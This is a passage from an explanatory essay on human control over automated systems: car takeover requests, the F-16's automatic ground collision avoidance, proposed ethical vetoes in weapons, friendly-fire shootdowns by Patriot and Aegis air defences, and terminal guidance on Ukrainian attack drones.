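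The hardest case is a driver who responds too soon. Suppose a car approaching roadworks too fast issues a request to take over. The driver looks up, takes the wheel after three seconds and hits a worker two seconds later. In Britain, the driver stops being the user-in-charge on taking control. The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* still gives the driver immunity if the offence results from something the car did earlier, but only if the person's driving after the takeover met the standard reasonably expected of a careful and competent driver "in the circumstances". A court would have to decide whether those circumstances include having had only three seconds to understand the road. If it decided they did not, the driver would be worse off for responding promptly than for leaving the car to drive.

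The British immunity can also be difficult to prove. A defendant who claims it must prove that they were the user-in-charge at the time and, normally, that the transition period had not ended. If the defendant can obtain and interpret the data from the car's recorder, it can establish when the request began and when the driver took over, but not what the driver had understood by then. Consumer Reports wants American crash reports to include whether the system had asked a person to intervene, which would at least make such cases easier to find.

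The protections also apply only to cars that count as self-driving. The British immunity will not cover a driver who misses a sudden failure while using partial automation. The blame can then be shared only through a claim against the manufacturer like *Benavides v. Tesla*, which took more than six years from crash to verdict.

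## Military systems that take control to prevent harm

A car with conditional automation hands the driving back to a person when it reaches its limits. Several American fighter aircraft carry a system that instead takes control from the pilot when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, flies it clear and returns control a few seconds later. This is the closest military equivalent of automatic emergency braking. Researchers have proposed giving weapons a similar power to refuse or abort an attack on people and places that the laws of war protect.

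### Pulling a fighter away from the ground

Fighter pilots sometimes fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground because they are distracted, have lost their sense of which way is up, or have fainted in a hard turn. Such crashes cause 26% of aircraft losses and 75% of F-16 pilot deaths, according to US Air Force statistics in *Auto GCAS*, a page by the F-16's manufacturer, Lockheed Martin. The Air Force tried warnings first, but Amy Burns, who managed its research programme on collision avoidance, told Air Force Magazine that the F-16 had received six different warning systems and the accident rate had not changed. Pilots who have fainted cannot respond to a warning, and others ignored or switched off systems that warned them too early.

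The automatic ground collision avoidance system (Auto GCAS), which entered service in 2014, does not depend on a response. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, and Skoog (2009), in *Flight Testing ACAT/FRRP*, describe how it works:

1. The aircraft's navigation equipment finds its position on a stored digital map of the terrain.
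2. The computer scans the map ahead and keeps the highest point at each distance, which gives a simple profile of the ground.
3. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it began to escape now, and adds a margin for errors in the map, the position and the prediction.
4. If that escape path touches the profile, the autopilot rolls the wings level and pulls up at 5 g, five times the force of normal gravity.
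5. Once the aircraft is clear of the terrain, the pilot has control again.

The system needs no new sensors and does not have to recognise anything, because mountains are fixed and already mapped. Uber's software, by contrast, lost track of Elaine Herzberg because it kept reclassifying her.

Earlier systems used height above the ground as their trigger, which works badly for an aircraft that can dive at any angle. Suppose a jet dives at 250 metres per second (900 km/h) and recovers with a 5 g pull, of which about 4 g is left to bend its path upwards. Ignoring the time it takes to roll:

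- Radius of the pull-out: 250² ÷ 39 ≈ 1,600 metres
- Height lost from a 30-degree dive: 1,600 × (1 − cos 30°) ≈ 210 metres
- Height lost from a 60-degree dive: 1,600 × (1 − cos 60°) ≈ 800 metres

Auto GCAS measures how much time remains before it would be too late to escape, rather than relying on a fixed height. A trigger set at 210 metres would be too low to prevent a crash in the steep dive, while one set at 800 metres would take over from the pilot nearly five seconds too early in the shallow dive.

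### How long it waits for the pilot

The designers had to find out how late pilots would willingly start a recovery. In test flights, pilots flew towards terrain, pulled up when they reached their own comfort threshold, and rated their anxiety at that moment to show whether they had pulled up earlier or later than they intended. Niedober and colleagues report that a single threshold fitted the results well. Pilots regard an automatic recovery as a nuisance if it starts more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when an aggressive pull-up would still miss the ground. The combined effect of errors in the map, the navigation and the prediction had to stay within those 1.5 seconds.

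Burns said that the system acts when between 0.25 and 0.8 seconds remain, when an alert pilot would normally have pulled up already. As that moment approaches, two arrowheads on the pilot's display move toward each other, and then a sound plays. Automatic braking in cars has no such clear threshold, because a driver who seems too late to brake may be about to steer instead.

The Air Force ranked the requirements, and Airman Magazine's *Point Of Recovery* explains what each meant:

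| Rank | Requirement | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Do no harm | Never lose control of the aircraft, exceed its limits or the pilot's, or create a new danger |
| 2 | Do not impede the pilot | Leave the pilot free to fly low, fight, use weapons and fly in close formation |
| 3 | Avoid collisions | Manoeuvre automatically to miss the ground |

The system's purpose is to prevent ground collisions, but this ranks last among its priorities. FAA VAIL Project's *The Ground Collision Avoidance System*, which describes an open-source version for other aircraft, explains that, as a result, the computer does nothing if it cannot verify which way up the aircraft is, because a wrong recovery could pull the aircraft into the ground. Pilots also turn off a system that interferes too often, and then it cannot save anyone.

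Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that the absence of false alarms mattered most to their trust. The pilots also liked that the system flew the recovery as they would have flown it themselves. The researchers warned that a pilot who believes the system will always step in may fly more aggressively and use it as a combat tool, although its designers assumed that pilots would fly as before.

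### What the pilot can overrule

Pilots can switch Auto GCAS off, but during a recovery they have only partial control. NLR, the Dutch aerospace research centre, quotes Mark Skoog, NASA's manager for the project, as saying that in tests, a pilot who moved the stick the wrong way for 0.3 seconds could lose hundreds of feet of height. The designers therefore prevented the pilot from rolling or yawing the aircraft during a recovery. The pilot can still pull up harder than the autopilot does, and can cancel the recovery with a switch on the stick or by pushing the stick with 19 pounds of force (about 85 newtons). UN rules allow a maximum of 50 newtons for overriding a car's lane keeping.

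The pilot can therefore assist the system freely but must make a deliberate effort to override it. A disoriented pilot may feel certain that the aircraft is climbing when it is diving, so an override that responded to a light touch would return control to the person whose mistake caused the emergency.

### The record

Before the system entered service, testers flew 103 flights with 1,670 automatic recoveries and no failures, according to Airman Magazine. The best-known rescue came on 5 May 2016, when a student pilot fainted in a turn of more than 8 g over the American Southwest. His F-16 fell from an altitude of more than three miles to below 4,400 feet while his instructor shouted at him to recover. In *Testers at Edwards meet with Auto GCAS survivor*, he recalls waking, seeing the ground approaching and beginning to pull. The system had already started to roll the aircraft upright.

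By the latest count, Auto GCAS has saved 13 pilots and 12 F-16s. NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026) reported on 2 December that Tal Galaor, who heads Lockheed Martin's Israeli arm, repeated those figures when she announced that Israel would install the system. The Aviationist's *Automatic Terrain Awareness and Warning System Certified on USMC F/A-18s* (2025) also counts three F-22s saved by a simpler version, which uses a preset minimum altitude instead of a terrain map. The US Marine Corps has a related system for its older F/A-18s, and the Navy is about to install Auto GCAS on its newer ones, according to Aviation Week.

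Most of the rescues are probably real, because the system takes over only after a normal pilot would have acted. But the manufacturer and the Air Force have an interest in a high count, and nobody can know whether a pilot would have recovered unaided. The FAA VAIL Project makes a less certain claim, that the F-16 has had no such crash since the system was installed. The US Air Force's Accident Investigation Board (2021) found that a disoriented pilot flew an F-16 into the ground in December 2020, so the claim can be true only of aircraft that had the system.

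The system first saved a pilot in November 2014, during an attack. According to Air Force Magazine, it pulled the pilot out of a steep strafing run (a dive to fire at a target on the ground) a split second before impact. The Air Force had therefore already accepted that a machine may interrupt a pilot who is using a weapon, if it does so to save the pilot. The question of whether an attack should also be interrupted to save the people below is much older in law than in engineering. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions (1977) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack when it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection.

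### Arkin's ethical governor

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, proposed building such restraint into armed robots. He argued that these robots might eventually obey the laws of war better than soldiers do, because they do not need to protect themselves and do not act from fear or anger. With Patrick Ulam and Brittany Duncan, he described the mechanism in *An Ethical Governor for Constraining Lethal Action in an Autonomous System* (2009). It is named after the device that keeps a steam engine's speed within safe limits.

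The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the weapon that would carry it out. It converts what the robot's sensors and orders indicate about the target into logical statements, and permits the robot to fire only if three conditions hold:

- The attack breaks no prohibition, such as a ban on firing at cultural or religious sites.
- At least one explicit obligation in the robot's orders requires the attack.
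- Some available combination of weapon, aim and firing position keeps the expected harm to civilians and their property within a limit that depends on the military importance of the target.

Without all three, the robot does not fire. Arkin also required two people to override the governor and force an attack it had blocked, but only one to cancel an attack it had allowed.

Arkin's team demonstrated the governor in a computer simulation. In one scenario, based on a real decision by American forces in Afghanistan in 2006, an armed drone found enemy fighters gathered in a cemetery and did not fire. The simulation gave the governor the facts about who the people were and where they stood. It therefore showed that software can apply such rules to a correct description of a scene, but not that a robot can produce the description. Noel Sharkey, a computer scientist who campaigns against autonomous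 weapons, argued in *The Evitability of Autonomous Robot Warfare* (2012) that robots could not reliably tell civilians from combatants, and that no measure exists for weighing civilian lives against military advantage.

The governor can permit an attack as well as block one. Arkin designed it for an autonomous weapon, a robot that finds and attacks targets by itself, so when the conditions hold, the software's permission is the last step before firing.

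### Minimally-just AI

*Artificial Intelligence in Weapons* (2018), by the Australian researchers Jason Scholz and Jai Galliott, contrasts a "maximally-just" machine, which would have to judge every attack as a good commander would, with a "minimally-just" one, which would only prevent some plainly unlawful attacks. With the minimally-just machine, a person would still choose the target. Software in the weapon would look for signs of protection, such as a red cross or red crescent, a known protected site or a person surrendering, and would withhold fire or abort if it found one. The software could work in an ordinary guided missile and would not need to be able to choose targets itself.

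This is much less demanding than Arkin's governor, because the machine need not weigh lives against military advantage. The tasks still differ in difficulty. Checking a location against a list resembles what Auto GCAS does with its map. Recognising a printed emblem is routine image recognition in good light, though smoke, damage and darkness make it harder. Recognising surrender is harder still, since the software must infer intent from raised hands, a dropped rifle or a white cloth. Scholz and Galliott argued for building such weapons but did not present a combat-tested one.

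The most important part of such a system might be a simple automatic check of a target's coordinates against a list of places that forces must not strike. On 3 October 2015, a US gunship fired on a hospital run by Médecins Sans Frontières in Kunduz, Afghanistan, and killed 42 people. The crew had mistaken it for a Taliban-held building. The US military's investigation found that no recognised medical emblem was readily visible to the crew at night, so software that looked for one would probably not have helped. But the hospital was on the US no-strike list. The crew had sent its coordinates to headquarters about a minute before firing, and nobody there noticed the match. An automatic check could have stopped the attack.

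### How a veto could fail

An enemy could fake the signs that stop an attack. If a painted cross stops every missile of a certain type, someone will paint one on an ammunition store. The law already forbids misuse of the emblem, and human soldiers face the same trick, but soldiers can become suspicious after being fooled once, whereas identical software in thousands of weapons can fail the same way until someone updates it. Letting a commander overrule the weapon's refusal, and be held responsible for doing so, would help when there is time. A missile travelling at 300 metres per second that detects an emblem from 1,500 metres away gives the commander five seconds to look, judge and respond.

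Faking matters less if a mistaken refusal is usually less harmful than a mistaken attack. Losing one attack on an ammunition store is a military setback, but killing patients is irreversible. A weapon's veto should therefore handle doubt differently from the aircraft system. When the data are uncertain, Auto GCAS does nothing and leaves the pilot flying, but a weapon's veto that did nothing would let the attack go ahead. "Do no harm" and "do not impede the pilot" are compatible in a cockpit but conflict in a weapon, so armed forces would have to decide which comes first. The 1977 protocol favours restraint, since it requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian in case of doubt.

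False reassurance is a more serious problem. Most civilians are protected but carry no emblem. Suppose that one in ten of the protected people and places an army might hit by mistake has a visible sign, and that the software recognises 90% of those signs. It would prevent 9% of the mistakes. If commanders then felt safe enough to launch 10% more attacks of the same kind, the benefit would disappear. A veto that caught half of all mistakes would still help unless the number of attacks doubled. Nobody has measured how commanders would respond, but Lyons and colleagues' worry about pilots flying more boldly applies here too.

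A veto may also make the attacks it does not block seem approved. An officer who knows that the weapon can block an attack may take the lack of a veto as a sign that the target is lawful, and may later cite it as a defence. Designers can reduce this risk by having the software report only vetoes and never display a target as cleared. Training can explain what the software cannot detect, which the tracing condition for meaningful human control would already require. The objection applies more strongly to Arkin's governor, because it does give permission to attack.

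These objections don't show that a weapon would be better without a veto. A coordinate check that prevents one attack on a hospital is worth having even if it misses other mistakes, as long as commanders don't become less careful.

### Power to stop and power to start

These cases support a distinction between the power to stop a lethal act and the power to begin one. A machine may have only the first, which Smith described as a machine veto. If the veto works as Scholz and Galliott intended, a person must still decide to attack, and the machine can only reduce the number of attacks. A recognisable hospital would then come under fire only if both the person and the machine failed. Nobody can reverse a mistaken attack, but a commander can often reissue an order that the machine wrongly refused.

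Stopping an attack can also cause harm. Soldiers under fire may die if their weapon blocks them from shooting at the people attacking them, and an aborted missile can still do damage where it lands. Some air defences fire automatically at incoming missiles because waiting can get people killed. An automatic veto is easiest to justify where the attacker can safely wait, as in a planned strike on a building.

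The distinction also depends on how precisely a person has chosen the target. When a commander orders an attack on one identified rocket launcher, the commander has chosen the target and the machine can cancel the attack. But if the order is to destroy every vehicle in an area except those the weapon's software recognises as protected, such as ambulances, the commander has left target selection to the machine, because the software's exclusions determine which vehicles the weapon will hit.

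## Air and missile defence that fires automatically

Warships and air-defence units have weapons that can pick a target and fire at it without anyone's approval. Armed forces accept this mainly because an incoming missile may leave a crew too little time to decide. In automatic mode these are autonomous weapons, though a crew supervises them. Three American systems, Phalanx, Aegis and Patriot, have been in service for decades, long enough to judge from their records how well crews supervise them.

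### From radar echo to launch

Phalanx is a radar-guided, rapid-firing gun that protects a single ship at short range. Aegis links a warship's radars, computers and missiles, and covers a much larger area. Patriot does similar work on land, with a radar, several launchers and a control station where two operators sit.

All three detect objects by their radar echoes. Boulanin and Verbruggen's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017) explains that air-defence software generally identifies a threat by its path and speed. The Phalanx software checks whether an object is approaching, whether its predicted path would hit the ship, and whether its speed falls within limits that the crew can adjust. It does not need to establish what the object is. If there are several threats, the gun fires at the most immediate one first.

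Aegis and Patriot monitor airspace that friendly and civilian aircraft also use, so they need more information. Patriot's software checks how an object is flying, where it came from and whether it is following the rules for that airspace. The battery can also send a coded radio signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically. This system, called identification friend or foe (IFF), can only confirm friends, because an aircraft that doesn't answer may be an enemy or may have a broken transponder or a missing code.

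The crew's part depends on the mode:

| Mode | What the machine does | What the crew decides |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | Tracks objects and displays them | What each object is, whether to attack it and when to fire |
| Semi-automatic | Also classifies and ranks threats, and prepares the launch | Whether to approve each attack |
| Automatic | Also fires at anything that meets its criteria | When to switch the mode on, and whether to stop an attack |

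A person is in the loop in semi-automatic mode and on the loop in automatic mode. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, Aegis crews use the fully automatic mode only to defend their own ship against cruise missiles. Short-range guns such as Phalanx probably run automatically by default, because they are the last line of defence, but there is little public information about how navies set them.

John Hawley, a US Army psychologist, worked on Patriot for more than 35 years. In *Patriot Wars* (2017), he describes the system's automatic mode as nearly all or nothing. Operators can stop an attack, even after launch, but have few ways to influence the software's earlier judgements.

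### How many seconds a crew has

A ship's radar cannot detect a missile flying just above the waves until it comes over the horizon, often 20 to 30 kilometres away. At 300 metres per second, a little below the speed of sound, a missile covers 20 kilometres in about 67 seconds. If the radar first detects it at 1.5 kilometres, the missile arrives 5 seconds later.

The crew cannot use all of this time, because the defending missile or shell also has to travel. With some illustrative speeds, the time left for a decision is:

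- Seen at 20 km, hit 5 km away by a missile averaging 900 m/s: (15,000 ÷ 300) − (5,000 ÷ 900) ≈ 44 seconds
- Seen at 1.5 km, hit 500 m away by shells averaging 1,000 m/s: (1,000 ÷ 300) − (500 ÷ 1,000) ≈ 2.8 seconds

In the second case, a person who takes 1.5 seconds to react has little more than a second to think. The argument for automation is the same as for emergency braking, which acts when the car can still react in time but the driver can't. In the first case, a person has plenty of time to press a button, but perhaps not to identify the object. If six missiles arrive together, the crew has about seven seconds for each. Hawley, who is generally wary of Patriot's automatic mode, accepts that a mass attack of this kind requires it.

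The comparison with braking fails when the machine is wrong, because a car that brakes by mistake may be hit from behind, whereas a missile fired at an airliner will probably kill everyone on board. Having little time to respond is a reason to let the machine act first, but it does not make the machine's identification more reliable.

Other features make these weapons easier to justify than most. They mainly target missiles, rockets and shells, which carry no people. Few civilians are near a warship at sea, and a commander decides when to switch on the automatic mode. On land, where mistakes are more likely to hit bystanders, armed forces have sometimes limited what the weapon can fire at. Boulanin and Verbruggen note that the shipboard Phalanx can also fire at fast attack boats, which carry people, while a land-based relative, Centurion, engages only incoming projectiles. But none of these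 features protects a pilot if the software classifies the aircraft as a missile.

### The British Tornado

At 2.48 a.m. on 23 March 2003, in the first days of the invasion of Iraq, an American Patriot missile struck a Royal Air Force Tornado descending towards its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the RAF inquiry.

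The Patriot crew had been watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles. Their software classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar signals, and their screen showed it coming straight at them. They tried IFF and got no reply. They had about a minute to decide, and they fired. Scharre (2016) reports in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* that the battery was in semi-automatic mode, so a person had to approve the launch.

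The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were based on missiles from all over the world instead of the few that Iraq might have used, and were broad enough that a descending Tornado met them. The Tornado's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure, which the cockpit may not have displayed. The battery could not try a second, unencrypted IFF code that all coalition aircraft used, because it did not have the codes loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew relied on a radio relay through a neighbouring battery and could not see the wider air picture. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation because the battery was cut off from its headquarters, not because it fired by itself.

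Training added to the time pressure. The army taught Patriot crews to "react quickly, engage early and to trust the Patriot system". The inquiry found that if this crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its path changed. But the crew believed a missile was coming at them, and waiting would have meant risking their lives on the chance that the software was wrong.

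US Central Command, which ran the war, reached a narrower conclusion. It blamed the misidentification on the aircraft's transponder and found that the crew had followed procedure and had not been negligent, according to *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The two findings are compatible, because a crew can follow every rule and still kill two allies if the rules require them to trust a classification that is too broad.

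### The US Navy F/A-18

Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot destroyed the radar with a missile. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that pilots had come to fear the batteries, which often locked on to their aircraft.

After the Tornado's loss, commanders wanted a chance to look again before a battery fired. Hawley writes that they kept batteries in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so the software could not fire until someone made a launcher ready.

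On 2 April, two batteries reported an incoming ballistic missile that did not exist. Investigators later attributed the track to electromagnetic interference, and Ding explains that Patriot radars working close together could produce such "ghost tracks" when they followed the same aircraft. The officer directing the batteries ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the officer meant only to prepare, and either did not know or had forgotten that the batteries were in automatic mode. Once the launchers were ready, the system fired. The interceptor's own seeker, searching for the missile, probably found a Navy F/A-18 instead. The jet's pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died at the age of 30.

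Central Command's public summary, however, could mean that the officer intended to fire. According to the summary, as quoted in NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the command centre "had to quickly launch a countermissile" and ordered a battery to launch status. Either way, he was responding to a missile that only the software had detected.

If Hawley is right, the standby rule failed because it put a human step in the wrong place. Making the launchers ready effectively gave permission to fire, although it looked like preparation. A commander who readies them expecting to make another decision before they fire has not really decided to fire. A driver who has just taken over from a car can make a similar mistake by thinking the car is still steering.

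An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer because he had not aborted the attack after launch. Hawley thought the board was judging in hindsight, since both crews had done what the Army had trained them to do. White's father, a former combat pilot, said, "I personally do not hold these young men responsible" (Ricks, 2004, *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*).

### A rare error among millions of chances

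Patriot engaged nine Iraqi ballistic missiles during the invasion and shot down all of them, by the Army's account in Riggs (2004), in *Blue On Blue*. It also engaged two friendly aircraft, a Tornado and an F/A-18, which were therefore the targets in two of its 11 engagements (18%). Ding counts three incidents in 12 engagements because he includes the F-16, although the Patriot did not fire in that case.

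The software's error rate looks much lower when measured against every aircraft its radars could have observed. Sixty Patriot batteries took part in the invasion and coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. In a review cited by Scharre, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, estimated that the batteries therefore had millions of possible chances to observe a friendly aircraft. If there were four million, two fatal errors would be a rate of one in two million. Coalition aircraft also flew about 4,600 sorties for each ballistic missile engaged. As with false braking, when real threats are this rare, a large share of even a very reliable detector's alarms can be false.

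This explains why Patriot could seem safer in a test on a firing range than it was in a crowded sky, but it does not excuse the known faults. The board reported that IFF had performed poorly in many training exercises and wrote that it "remains puzzled" that nobody had properly fixed it.

### What changed afterwards

The Air Force, which controls Patriot operations, withdrew the batteries' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its specific approval for each launch. Hawley writes that ballistic missiles often arrive before approval can be given, so the decision in effect removed Patriot from combat. Iraq launched no more missiles, so the restriction was never tested in an attack. It was still in place when Hawley wrote in 2017.

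The Army added checks before a launch and began teaching trainees how to question the software's classifications. In Britain, the head of the RAF's Strike Command recommended that every crew test their aircraft's IFF with a controller after take-off, and that the Tornado's cockpit warn of every kind of IFF failure.

Scharre wrote in 2016 that the Army had corrected the problems behind the two shootdowns. But a year later Hawley, who had worked on those problems inside the Army, wrote that training was not much longer than before, soldiers still left the job before they became expert, and similar mistakes still happened in tests when events did not follow the script.

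The general in charge of air-defence training asked Hawley's laboratory how to keep a crew alert through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley essentially answered that nobody can do this reliably, which fits the research on complacency among people who supervise machines. He concluded that an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is in practice fully automatic, whatever mode it is set to.

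Ding traces the problem further back, to how the Pentagon buys software. Patriot's manufacturer, Raytheon, put off most testing with soldiers until the design was almost finished, when basic changes were too expensive. Better training then had to compensate for weaknesses that earlier testing might have removed.

### When the crew gives the order

Such mistakes can also happen when a person must approve each attack. On 3 July 1988, the Aegis cruiser USS *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from a nearby airport used by civilian and military aircraft. The captain decided to fire four minutes after the airliner appeared on radar. Two missiles destroyed it and killed all 290 people on board.

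Aegis had correctly shown the airliner climbing, but the crew told the captain that it was descending towards them. This may have been because Aegis had automatically given the airliner a new track number and reassigned the old one to a US Navy aircraft that was landing far away. A crew member who asked about the old number would have received the Navy aircraft's altitude. Ding adds that the display did not show whether a target was climbing or descending, so operators had to compare readings taken at different times. Matt Jaffe, an engineer who had used similar systems in the Vietnam War, had argued in the 1970s for adding an indicator that showed this, but his managers rejected the idea.

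USS *Sides*, a nearby frigate without Aegis, had the same radar data, but its captain held fire because the aircraft was not behaving like an attacker. People can therefore make such decisions well, but they need clear information and enough experience to question it.

In January 2020, an Iranian crew using a Russian-made Tor system shot down Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 and killed 176 people. An Iranian commander said that the operator had mistaken the airliner for a cruise missile, could not reach his superiors and had about ten seconds to decide. In *Meaning-less Human Control*, Bode and Watts (2021) infer that the system was probably in manual mode, because an airliner flies so differently from a cruise missile that the software should not have confused them.

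The degree of automation is clearer in a more recent case. In December 2024, the Aegis cruiser USS *Gettysburg* mistakenly shot down an American F/A-18 over the Red Sea, and both crew members ejected and survived. The US Navy's investigation faulted the captain's decision to fire, so the launch was not automatic.

### How a smaller human role came to seem normal

International relations scholars Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts argue that air defence has already changed what armed forces regard as adequate human control. They catalogued 28 systems and examined four that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that operators had gone from controlling weapons to monitoring them over several decades. Engineers added one function at a time, and nobody had to decide whether the combined result was acceptable.

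They use *meaningless* control to mean two things. An operator may have too little time or information to judge a particular attack, and the human role may shrink over the years until "control" describes much less than it once did. They call the result an unspoken norm, in which states come to accept that a person who can only veto an attack has sufficient control, because their existing weapons work that way. Diplomats may then agree on a demanding phrase such as "meaningful human control" while their armed forces interpret it much more weakly in practice.

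Patriot's history, as Hawley tells it, fits this account well. Its automatic mode came from Safeguard, a system designed to stop nuclear missiles at the edge of space, where there were no friendly aircraft to hit. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it advised against using that mode. Upgrades from 1988 let Patriot engage short-range ballistic missiles, which were too fast for step-by-step human control, and crews switched the automatic mode on in the 1991 Gulf War. There were reports of near misses with friendly aircraft. The Army was nevertheless confident after the war, reduced its crews' training and experience, and took the same mode to Iraq in 2003. It had a reason for each step, but it ended up using a mode designed for airspace without friendly aircraft in some of the busiest airspace in the world.

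The law did little to stop this. Since 1987 an American statute has required an "affirmative human decision" before such missile defences fire, but does not define the phrase. Hawley writes that officials thought little more than "a warm body" at the controls would meet the requirement.

Supporters reply that these systems save lives. In May 1987, two Iraqi missiles hit the frigate USS *Stark* and killed 37 sailors. Its captain had watched the Iraqi aircraft approach and decided not to engage, and the crew had left the ship's Phalanx on standby. Patriot's record in 2003 also counts in its favour, although official figures deserve caution. After the 1991 war, the Army claimed to have destroyed 79% of the Scud missiles fired at Saudi Arabia and 40% of those fired at Israel, but a congressional report put the success rate below 9%. Even a rate much lower than the Army claimed may be worth having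 when the alternative is to let every missile through.

This reply shows that automatic defence can be justified, and Bode and Watts can accept this. They argue that armed forces adopted it without examining what was left for the crew to do. A Patriot system may save a city from a missile and still leave its operators no realistic chance of recognising a friendly aircraft.

A second reply is that crews rarely use the fully automatic modes. That seems true of Aegis but less so of Phalanx, and American forces used Patriot's automatic mode in both wars with Iraq. The reply also doesn't cover launches that a person approves, such as the one that killed the Tornado's crew. The person who approved that launch relied on a classification that he had little means of checking.

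Bode and Watts's evidence is limited because they chose four failures, which cannot show how often operators caught the machine's mistakes. Automation can also be reversed, as when the Air Force removed Patriot batteries' power to fire after two accidents. The acceptance is no longer entirely unspoken either, because US policy now openly makes an exception for supervised defences of this kind.

Their case is therefore stronger as an account of how the human role shrank than as proof that it must keep shrinking. They propose that operators should understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know what is happening around them, and be able to question the machine's choice. These conditions resemble the tracing requirement but apply to the person at the controls. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado met none of them fully. A Phalanx crew with less than three seconds could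 not question the machine's choice at all, so anyone who accepts that use must rely on human judgement earlier, when people decide to switch the gun on and set limits on what it may hit.

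## Attack drones and targeting software in current wars

Air-defence weapons mostly fire at incoming missiles and aircraft. Armed forces use attack drones and targeting software to look for vehicles, buildings and individual people, often where civilians live. In July 2026 a drone killed three civilians in Ukraine, and Ukrainian investigators said no person had picked the final target.

### Between a person firing and a machine firing

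In *Adapting the Law of Armed Conflict to Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2014), the legal scholars Anderson, Reisner and Waxman predicted that autonomous weapons would arrive "one small automated step at a time" and sketched a sequence of three arrangements that might come before full autonomy. The table adds full autonomy as the last row and places real systems in the sequence.

| Arrangement | What the machine does | What the person does | Real systems |
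|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | Reports a possible target | Decides whether to fire | Target recognition on piloted drones; the American Maven software |
| Veto | Starts an attack | May stop it | Patriot and Phalanx in automatic mode |
| Permission by exception | Selects and fires, but asks first if it expects civilian harm above a set level | Decides only the cases the machine refers | None confirmed |
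| Full autonomy | Selects and attacks once activated | Decides beforehand where and when to use it | Israel's Harpy; by Ukrainian accounts, a Russian drone in 2026 |

In 2014, no weapon could estimate civilian harm as part of its own targeting decisions. Anderson and colleagues expected full autonomy to stay rare for the foreseeable future, but they called the boundary between a highly automated weapon and an autonomous one "very thin and, in practice, unstable". A weapon whose human supervisor can veto its decisions becomes autonomous in practice as soon as the supervisor loses contact with it.

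A veto works only if the person can send a message to the weapon, and permission by exception works only if the weapon can also send one back. This matters most for drones, which may be many kilometres away in an area where the enemy is jamming radio signals, whereas the crew of a ship's gun sits close to it. If an army automates a drone because it expects to lose the link, it can't rely on either arrangement. The drone goes straight from a person choosing the target to nobody being able to intervene, which is roughly what has happened in Ukraine.

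### Why pilots hand over the last stretch

Most small attack drones in the war began as remotely piloted aircraft. The pilot of a first-person-view (FPV) drone watches live video from its camera, searches for and recognises targets, chooses one, and steers the drone into it. The drone itself therefore has little autonomy.

*Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, an early 2025 report by the American think tank CSIS, draws on dozens of interviews with Ukrainian officials and with Ukrainian and American manufacturers. It describes why remote piloting often fails. Both armies jam the radio link, often around valuable vehicles, so a pilot may lose control of the drone during its final approach. Hills and buildings also block the signal, and Ukrainian jamming sometimes disables Ukrainian drones.

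Drones also miss because the signal can lag by two to three seconds, in which time a lorry moving at 40 km/h travels 22 to 33 metres. FPV drones are also hard to fly, and Ukraine is short of soldiers. CSIS reports that with automatic guidance, a new operator needs between half an hour and a day of training, compared with many hours of flying before.

Competition also pushes armies to automate. Scharre told 80,000 Hours that Robert Work, a former deputy US defence secretary, had asked how America would respond if its rivals' machines made worse decisions but made them faster. The two armies in Ukraine face this pressure even without superhuman speed, because if only one side's drones can still hit their targets when the radio link fails, the other side has a strong reason to copy them.

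### Terminal guidance

Terminal guidance was the first widespread answer to jamming. The pilot flies the drone to the area, finds a target on the screen and locks on to it. Software then tracks the target in the camera image and steers the drone to it, so the attack can continue even if jamming cuts the link to the pilot.

The pilot has still chosen the target, so the drone remains semi-autonomous. What changes is how long the pilot's decision has to stay valid. According to CSIS, automatic recognition worked at about 300 metres at first, then at an average of one kilometre in combat, and at up to two kilometres in the best conditions. If a drone flies at 25 metres per second and the pilot locks on at each of these distances:

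- From 300 metres: 300 ÷ 25 = 12 seconds to impact
- From 1 kilometre: 1,000 ÷ 25 = 40 seconds
- From 2 kilometres: 2,000 ÷ 25 = 80 seconds

A person walking at an ordinary pace covers more than 50 metres in 40 seconds. In that time, a civilian could reach the vehicle, or its crew could climb out and surrender. If the link holds, the pilot may still be able to adjust the drone's path, but if jamming cuts the link, the pilot cannot change the earlier decision.

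Terminal guidance improves a drone's aim, but locking on from further away lengthens the time between the last human judgement and the explosion. This complicates Anderson and colleagues' argument for automation, that a faster weapon can protect civilians because less can change between identifying a target and hitting it. Software that could abort the attack on detecting a protected emblem, as Scholz and Galliott proposed, would be most useful after the last human judgement.

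People can choose a target more carefully for a drone that flies partly by itself than for one steered by hand. Ukrainian long-range drones navigate part of their route to Russian oil refineries by themselves. One operator told CSIS that he usually receives a plan of 15 to 20 pages describing the target and the mission minute by minute, and operators mostly fly the final approach by hand. An FPV pilot, by contrast, may steer nearly all the way but have only seconds to identify a shape on a poor video feed.

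### When the machine starts to choose

Some guidance software can also recognise types of target, such as tanks, lorries and people. In the alert arrangement, the software detects an object, classifies it and marks it on the pilot's screen.

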